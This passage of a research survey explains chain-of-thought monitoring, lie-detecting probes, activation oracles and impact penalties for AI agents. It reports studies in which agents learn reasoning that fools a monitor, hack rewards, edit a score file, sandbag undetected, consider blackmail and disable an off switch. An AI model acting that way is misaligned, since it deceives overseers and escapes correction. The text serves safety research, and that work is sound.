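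Anwar and colleagues later tested this on a smaller scale, partly with a coding task modelled on one by Baker and colleagues. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as both agent and monitor. The agent saw two tests that its program had to pass, and the researchers held back a third to detect programs that worked only for the visible two. They first gave the agent some examples of cheating, so that it would explore both cheating and solving the task properly. The agent then earned reward for passing the visible tests, and more when the monitor judged its reasoning honest.

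The agent cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. It then learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted, and went back to cheating. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The resulting text didn't look suspicious. A separate language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how readable it was and how fully it explained the answer. Adding the monitor's reward left readability at 4.0 and raised completeness from 0.81 to 1.67, even though the monitor had become less accurate. A readable and detailed chain of thought can therefore be a poor guide to what the agent does.

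Anwar and colleagues also found that an agent can obfuscate its reasoning even when no monitor penalizes it. In one environment, the agent solved difficult math problems, but a deliberate flaw gave full reward to any negative number. Trained only on this reward, the agent learned to write what looked like genuine working, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Something similar happened when the agent translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and earned reward for anything that compiled. Keeping the monitor out of the reward therefore removes only one of the causes of obfuscation.

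According to Guan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought. Its developers can still read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in the reward, much as they can with confessions. But they give up the option of automatically penalising whatever the monitor finds.

Anwar and colleagues think some pressure on the reasoning can be helpful if it has a different aim. They reward the agent when its output fits its own reasoning better than it fits the other reasoning that the agent wrote for the same prompt:

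$$\hat I = \log \pi(o \mid z,x) - \log\left(\text{average of } \pi(o \mid z_k,x) \text{ over 16 attempts}\right)$$

Here $\pi(o \mid z,x)$ is the probability that the agent gives output $o$ after prompt $x$ and reasoning $z$. If this probability is 0.8 after the agent's actual reasoning and 0.2 on average across all 16 attempts, $\hat I$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Honest-looking reasoning followed by a cheat should score poorly, because the same cheat would be about as likely after the reasoning from almost any other attempt.

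With this extra reward, the agent learned to stop cheating on the coding task and never started cheating on the mathematics problems, even though the monitor's reward was still in place. On the Lean task, it cheated less but did not stop.

An agent could raise its score under this method by repeating the answer in its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of its chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. They consider gaming rare, because a judge found an explicit intention to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases. But the increase in repetition suggests that the reward may become less informative once a model has learned what earns it.

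### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, including its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its own misbehaviour. Models can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, and OpenAI found that Astra was better at this than Sol.

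Two other changes accompanied the decline. First, Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. On such tasks, a monitor can check only the agent's actions.

Second, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol. *Controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or style of its reasoning. It matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so without being asked. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in Sol to 60.9% in Astra.

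Those percentages don't show how much misbehaviour a monitor would miss. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models, using instructions to add something to the reasoning, change its style or leave something out. The relationship between the two depended on the type of instruction and the monitorability test.

OpenAI is still investigating why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't responsible. The rise correlates with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. Unlike in earlier models, controllability increased markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2025 finding that reinforcement learning leaves monitorability largely intact came from two earlier runs, so it may not apply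 to models like Astra.

OpenAI also reports that Astra doesn't seem able to hide the reasoning it needs inside text about something else. If so, the risk of evasion is mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning. Outside critics doubt that the evidence supports OpenAI's claim. One reason for doubt is that, according to the system card itself, Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Failing a test of its ability to hide reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

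In the system card, OpenAI justifies releasing Astra anyway mainly by arguing that it misbehaves less. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI based those flags on the model's chain of thought. If Astra writes less incriminating reasoning, part of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor failed to recognise.

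Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that, at the highest reasoning effort, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence either way.

How much the decline matters depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the agent's reasoning. On the shared server, for example, a monitor could flag the deletion of a colleague's only copy. But without the reasoning, it could not easily tell whether a wrong summary was a mistake or a lie. OpenAI considers sandbagging in safety research an especially hard case, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that lacks the skill.

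OpenAI now monitors all the work Astra does with tools, and the monitors see both its reasoning and its actions. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. If later models show a similar decline, OpenAI expects it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

### Models that reason in loops

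Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to *recurrent depth*, an architecture in which a model applies the same layers to its activations several times before it writes the next word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) describes Astra's use of such an architecture as speculation. The concern applies whether or not Astra uses one, because any model that can do more computation between words has less need to write down its intermediate steps.

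An ordinary language model passes each word through its stack of layers once. A looped model with $L$ layers and $T$ loops passes it through the same stack $T$ times, which gives an effective depth of

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L \times T$$

The model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, for example, has 48 layers and normally loops through them four times, so each word goes through 192 layers' worth of computation. The loops share parameters, so they don't make the model larger. Researchers can change the number of loops in an Ouro model without retraining it, which lets them vary the amount of unwritten computation and keep everything else the same.

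Wang and colleagues did this with two Ouro models on eight tasks, mostly with hints in the prompt. They measured how often the chain of thought revealed that the model had used the hint, and scored it in much the same way as OpenAI's intervention tests. The clearest declines came when the prompt also told the model not to reveal this. For the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the scores were:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
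|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores based on the chain of thought stayed relatively stable. The models solved most tasks about as well with six or eight loops as with four, and changes in their success rate didn't significantly correlate with changes in monitorability, so the declines don't seem to come simply from the models getting worse at the tasks. In some examples with more loops, the model treated the hint as an independent check on its answer or left it out.

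These are small models from a single family, and eight loops is twice their default number. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training data and methods, so it could have missed a modest effect of the architecture.

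## Reading the agent's internal activations

A chain-of-thought monitor has little to read when an agent doesn't write down its reasoning, but the network still has to compute activations to produce each word. An overseer who can read these activations could check a claim as the agent makes it, and could also change an activation to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Activations are hard to interpret because the network computes thousands of unlabelled numbers in each layer for every word.

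### Fitting a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the agent's behaviour from its activations. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers build one that detects lies roughly as follows:

1. They collect labelled cases. They ask the model factual questions, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie, and keep only the questions that it answers correctly without either instruction.
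2. They record the model's activations at one layer for each answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, used layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B when reproducing an earlier probe.
3. They fit a direction, which is the list of weights $w$. The simplest choice is the average activations of the lies minus those of the honest answers.
4. They set a threshold by running the probe on ordinary, harmless responses and picking a score that only 1% of them exceed.
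5. They score new responses with $s = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations, and flag any response above the threshold.

Suppose a response had only two activations. If honest answers average $(1, 2)$ and lies average $(3, 1)$, then $w = (2, -1)$. The average honest answer scores $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$ and the average lie scores $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. With a threshold of 3, a new response with activations $(2.5, 1.5)$ scores 3.5, so the probe flags it.

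A flag is weaker evidence than these steps suggest if lies are rare. Suppose an agent gives 100,000 responses a day and 100 of them are lies. A probe that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses will flag 90 lies and 999 honest responses. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

Catching all 100 lies would raise the share of flagged responses that are lies to only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, so when lies are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. An overseer could still use the weaker probe to select 1,089 responses for close reading, but not to punish the agent automatically.

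### Alice, Bob and the correct answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues ran an early test of whether probes can recover knowledge that a model doesn't state. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it called $23 + 45 = 78$ true.

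Mallen and colleagues fitted their probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either one. This is a simpler form of the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, with the model's output in place of a person's beliefs. The two answers differ on Bob's prompts, so testing a probe there shows which one it learned to track.

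The probes mostly tracked the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this with *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

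The best method recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. This is closer to real oversight, where people can label only the easy cases. The floor AUROC was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, reaching about 0.785.

Methods that look for truth without labels did worse. One of them searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the prompts, including Bob's.

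These results show that a network can still represent a correct answer while outputting a wrong one. But the models were small by current standards. A name in the prompt triggered their errors, and the models had no incentive to conceal the correct answer.

### From wrong answers to lies

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used probes to detect deception. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they fitted the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on models that deceived spontaneously, for instance about insider trading. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

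The UK's AI Security Institute repeated this work for *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual words, although the probe judges a whole response by its average score. After the researchers corrected this, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

They then compared this probe with a new one. After each response, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. The new probe can therefore detect a lie even when the model denies it. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, both probes tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models.

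The researchers also trained 13 models to conceal something. For example, one treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The table compares the median results on these models with the median results on the original models when prompted to lie. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

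| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 2025 probe | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Follow-up probe | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

AUROC measures how often a probe scores lies above honest responses, whatever the threshold, and the 2025 probe still did so more often than not. But its threshold no longer separated the two, so an overseer using the probe as intended would have done little better than chance.

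The researchers tested whether training caused the probes' poor results by giving ordinary models the same gender secret in a prompt. The 2025 probe did badly on these models too, so it seems to miss this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training a model to lie changes something the follow-up probe relies on.

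### What a probe picks up instead

A probe trained to detect lying learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may be something other than lying. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instruction. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report results consistent with this. They trained probes on instructed lies for four language models, then tested the probes on other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful intention. With full access to the layers and the most training data, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on the other kinds.

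More training data usually made the transfer worse. Beyond about 560 examples, activation probes kept improving on instructed lies but got worse on the new ones. On Llama, the decline was smallest in a game whose prompts can also tell the model to lie, which is consistent with the probes having partly learned to detect instructions. When Llama was under pressure and gave a different answer from its usual one, its probe scored 0.49, no better than chance.

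Writing style is another possible confound. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe for a billion-parameter model scored 0.999 on data like its training data. The study tested such probes on honest and deceptive responses in eight styles, including pirate speech and Shakespearean English. It also added four of the styles to the training data to see whether the probes were fragile because their training examples were too narrow.

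*Rift* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a probe fitted on Qwen models detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, without training on them. The researchers compared models by how similar each activation was to 48 shared reference points. The result also held when the training and test prompts elicited lies in different ways. But the models were prompted to lie, so the finding is compatible with the poor results on models trained to lie.

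Even a probe that transfers may not identify what causes the behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes what a probe can read in a network from what drives the network's output, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* likewise found that the ability to detect deception does not always come with the ability to control it. A probe can still usefully warn developers of the behaviour without identifying its cause, but they need to know the cause if they want to remove the behaviour.

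*Did you lie?* did not test models trained against a detector, and such training could teach an agent to evade a probe rather than to be honest.

### The missing labels

All these scores depend on researchers knowing which responses are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they often don't. In the dangerous cases, a model misleads strategically, because of what it expects its audience to believe, as a poker player does when she bluffs. Many of the available examples may be closer to instinct, like an opossum playing dead to mislead predators.

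Smith and colleagues give the loan experiment from *MONA* as an example. The model may have planned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more critically. They expect it was a habit, because the training environment was so narrow. So it is unclear whether a good deception detector should have flagged the summaries.

It is also unclear whether a model prompted to deceive is really trying to deceive anyone. It may just be playing a dishonest character as instructed, with no intention of misleading anybody. The prompt can also change what the model believes, so a false statement may be sincere. To settle such questions, researchers can vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes with what the other party believes. Smith and colleagues use the analogy of a dog that whines at the door because it wants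 to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to make the owner believe anything.

Even a model trained to lie may not believe anything different from what it says. Researchers at the AI Security Institute looked at seven families of publicly available models with hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For example, a model that denies knowing the user's gender may have learned to say so without ever knowing the gender.

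For their own models, they used tasks that depended on the hidden belief but didn't mention it. For example, when the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model wrote *je suis allée*, the form for a female speaker. Their best gender-secret model behaved as if it held the belief in 78% of these tasks. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was male in 23% of its responses.

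The researchers also discarded responses whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. A chain-of-thought judge then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, well above both probes, but the researchers had selected cases that such a judge could read. This circularity is hard to avoid. Researchers need some method of detecting a lie before they can prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says, so the test leaves out lies that no method can detect.

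Bad labels can also make a probe look worse than it is. The same researchers found labelling errors in the tests where models lie under pressure. Goyal and colleagues also used these tests, so the errors may explain some of the failure to transfer.

### Questions in ordinary language

A probe answers only the question its builders chose in advance. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study and train it with a LoRA adapter. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, they add an activation $v$ from the other model to the oracle's own activation $h$:

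$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ but rescales it to the size of $h$, so that activations from different sources have a comparable effect. The oracle is trained on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions the other model received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicts the words before or after the point where the activations came from.

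One test uses a game from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), in which a model learns to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Across 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals. In a second test, the model followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a text-only method did better than the oracle.

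Researchers can check these answers because they planted the secrets. An overseer who doesn't know the secret can't check them, and the oracle often guesses wrong and hasn't been trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem: an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that, so the overseer would learn nothing they couldn't learn from reading the text.

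To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The sentence doesn't mention Maria's favourite food, so an oracle can name it correctly only by reading the activations or by luck. Oracles for the publicly available models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

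*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then asks again with the two options reversed. Averaging the results cancels out a bias toward whichever option comes last, but the oracle can still be consistently wrong.

### Words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, describes a method that doesn't involve training a second model. Their *Jacobian lens* finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. They nudge the activations at a layer, calculate how this changes the final layer, and average the effect over 1,000 prompts:

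$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ for the word at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same or a later position. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words.

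To check whether such a list reflects something the model uses, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the component for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" and left the rest alone, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the activations the lens reads affect what the model reports.

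The lens also picked up concerns that the model didn't mention. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. While it typed the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation".

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model responded. Without intervention, the model called the scenario a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the components for about 30 such words, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test.

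The method names only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to a reader. Well-practised behaviour may also bypass the part of the network that the method reads. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the method sufficient on its own for monitoring a model.

### The search for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal without knowing it in advance. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to believe that the systems scoring its answers during training have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights and training data found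 the objective, while a team that could only send it prompts did not.

This is good evidence that access beyond ordinary conversation helps, but it doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because someone can discover an objective from the training data without looking inside the network.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readings even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers already knew the objective and counted those two words. An auditor who did not know it would have to notice them in a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

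Goyal and colleagues varied the probes' access to the models separately from the amount of data to measure how much access helped. In detecting instructed lies, probes given 3,000 examples of the models' text and word probabilities reached an average AUROC of 0.90. Probes that could also read the layer nearest the output reached 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Full access added 0.21 over the text alone for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma.

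Access helped less reliably on unfamiliar lies. When models chose a different answer under pressure, the probes did best with text and word probabilities, and slightly worse when also given activations.

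## Choosing what to compare the world with

An impact penalty doesn't depend on an overseer noticing anything, unlike confessions, chain-of-thought monitors and probes. To calculate it, a designer must choose a state of the world to compare with the actual one, and several natural choices reward the agent for unwanted behaviour.

### Side effects and follow-on effects

A *side effect* is a change an agent causes that is neither part of its task nor needed for it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two irreversible changes. One agent breaks a vase that stands on the shortest route from A to B, and another breaks eggs to make an omelette. Only the broken vase is a side effect, because the first agent could have walked around it with a small delay, while making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

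Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, further narrow the term "side effects" to those that would remain if the agent followed the best possible policy for its reward. A robot that knocks over a vase while still learning to walk raises a different problem, known as safe exploration.

Completing a task also has consequences, and these are often the reason for doing it. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI system that builds a house. Tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials would be a side effect. Somebody moving in, and perhaps finding a better job as a result, would be *follow-on effects*. A penalty on all change applies to both kinds of effect. The system may therefore get a lower penalty if it builds the house and then keeps the owner out, because an empty house changes the world less than an occupied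 one.

Taylor and colleagues suggest using cause and effect to separate follow-on effects from the effects that should be penalized. If the system's model of the world records what causes what, the follow-on effects are roughly the events that the finished house causes. The penalty could exempt these events, such as the owner's new life, and still count the demolition next door, which the finished house doesn't cause. This rule doesn't fully match what people want. A badly designed house may collapse years later, a consequence that nobody intended. Spending money on materials isn't a consequence of the finished house, but the owner accepts it. Taylor and colleagues would have the system ask its operator about such cases, which makes the penalty depend on oversight again.

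### Rules for a tidy software agent

Weld and Etzioni worked on this problem in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), long before it had its current name. In one of their examples, which is similar to the shared server case, a software agent has to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of rule for planning programs.

A *dont-disturb* rule names a condition that the agent must never make false, such as "every file is still on the disk or has a copy on tape". If a planned deletion would break the rule, the planner can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. If neither works, the agent refuses the order.

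A *restore* rule only requires the agent to clean up at the end, for instance by recompressing any file it had to uncompress. The task takes priority over this kind of rule, so the agent will leave a file uncompressed if it can't carry out an order otherwise.

Both kinds of rule compare the world with its state at the time of the command. If a file that should be private is already readable by everyone, the agent doesn't have to fix it. This works because Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent changes the world. Somebody also has to write each rule separately, because a single blanket rule would be too strict. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that must always be able to return to the starting state can never make an omelette, even if its user wants one.

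### The general form of the penalty

A penalty is more flexible than a rule because a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh it. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is the state to compare it with, the *deviation measure* $d$ expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and $\beta$ sets that number's weight.

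Suppose that $\beta$ is 10 and that breaking a vase and breaking the eggs each give a deviation of 0.5, so the penalty for each is 5 points. If the extra time needed to walk round the vase loses the agent 1 point, the agent walks round it. If the omelette earns 50 points, the agent breaks the eggs and nets 45. The formula therefore works without a label for which change is a side effect, as long as $\beta$ is about right.

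### A world in which nobody turned the AI on

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017; first written in 2015) uses the world in which the AI never came on as its baseline. In the paper's imagined setup, the signal to start the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The AI predicts the world in both cases and is penalized for the difference.

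The two worlds will always differ in the position of individual atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare only coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, but use millions or billions of them. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of these. If $V$ is the full list of features and $v$ is one possible set of values, a simple version of the penalty is

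$$R = \max_v \left| P(V=v \mid X) - P(V=v \mid \neg X) \right|$$

Taylor and colleagues describe the same idea as a comparison between the agent's policy and a *null policy*, written $\varnothing$.

Comparing probabilities avoids penalizing the AI for effects it couldn't have foreseen. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, changes his mind, and Alice beats Bob. If the AI had put Alice's chances at 50% with or without the apricots, the difference between the two predictions is zero. If it had planned a campaign that would raise her chances to 90%, the difference would be 40 percentage points.

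Most later penalties compare the actual state with one predicted state, so they lose this protection. Lindner and colleagues warned that in a chaotic environment, almost any action makes the world look very different from the baseline. The agent then does nothing if $\beta$ is large, and may ignore real damage along with the noise if $\beta$ is small. They recommended going back to probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working penalty that did so.

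Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed a way to avoid penalizing wanted effects. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a year later its owners announce that this stock did best. The penalty can compare worlds with and without the AI, counting only those in which the owners make that announcement. Without the AI, a random pick would have led to it one time in a thousand. The owners get rich in both cases, so the consequences of their wealth mostly cancel out, and the AI gains nothing by keeping them from getting rich. This is safe only if success without the AI isn't too unlikely. The method therefore suits picking a stock better than building a house, because a house is very unlikely to appear by chance.

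A world where the AI never came on also differs from one where it is running but idle. People react to an AI's presence, and if it fails to switch on, they will probably try again. Armstrong and Levinstein propose putting the AI in a sealed box so that nobody can see whether it is active. Later researchers mostly avoid the issue by giving the agent a *no-op*, an action that does nothing, and simulating what would happen if it took only that action.

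### The starting state and the sushi

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, but some things change without the agent. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, note that this baseline can penalise an agent even for the moving hands of a clock. The agent may therefore try to stop changes it didn't cause, which is called *interference*. On the shared server, colleagues change the disk from its starting state when they save new files overnight, so the agent could lower its penalty by locking them out.

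Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a precise test for this. Remove the task reward, so that only the penalty or bonus for side effects remains. The agent now has no reason to do anything except what would happen by default. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy $\pi$ still does better than the default policy $\pi'$:

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

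where $W$ is the discounted total that a policy earns without the task reward, beginning in the starting state $s_0$.

The 2018 paper tested for interference in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using two of the three deviation measures learned to knock the dish off, because once the person has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to a state that contains it.

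### Inaction and the rescued vase

The *inaction baseline* is a simulation of the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen.

A problem arises when the agent's task is to prevent something. In the second test, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The actual world then contains an intact vase, while the baseline world contains a broken one. The agent can remove this difference by putting the vase back on the belt. When an agent undoes what it achieved to lower the penalty, this is a form of *offsetting*.

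Suppose the penalty for the difference is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase alone ends up with $50 - 15 = 35$ points, while one that lets the vase break after three steps ends up with $50 - 3 = 47$. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to let the vase break and, for the same reason, to keep the owner out of the new house.

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove this incentive. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing. The agent receives a penalty once for taking the vase off the belt, in the same step that it earns the reward. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in both the actual world and the baseline, so the agent avoids no penalty by breaking it.

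Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several deviation measures. The table shows the results for relative reachability, in the version that counts how many states the agent has made unreachable or slower to reach.

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then breaks it |
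| Inaction at this step | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, on a scale where 0 is the bad behaviour and 1 is the best possible behaviour. The agents that failed scored 0, so a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty.

A poor baseline does harm only if the deviation measure penalises the relevant change. One measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. In the sushi test, the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and gives the agent no reason to touch the dish. Other measures did not penalise changes that the agent could reverse. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so agents using these measures received no penalty for rescuing the vase and had nothing to offset.

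The failures in these tests are more informative than the successes, because they occurred even with the most favorable $\beta$ tried. For every combination, the researchers tested values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had such a score wouldn't need a penalty, and the successful combinations might do worse if $\beta$ were chosen without that score.

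Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the environment serves people's interests. Comparing with the starting state makes sense if people have already arranged the world as they like it. Comparing with inaction since the start makes sense if the processes already under way will lead to good results. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep responding to what the agent does.

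### Catching damage that comes later

In its plain form, the stepwise baseline does not penalize any damage that takes more than one step to occur. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, so there is no penalty. The agent is not penalized when the vase hits the ground either, because it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing for that last step.

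Penalizing such effects requires predicting them. At every step, a model of the environment simulates two futures, one following the agent's action and the other following a no-op in its place. The agent does nothing more in either future. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, so their comparison misses anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, with less weight on distant ones.

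An example with an off switch shows how much a one-step comparison can miss. The environment shuts the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the penalty depends on how long the agent could stay on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch rather than being shut down changes this discounted total by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{0.004} = 250$$

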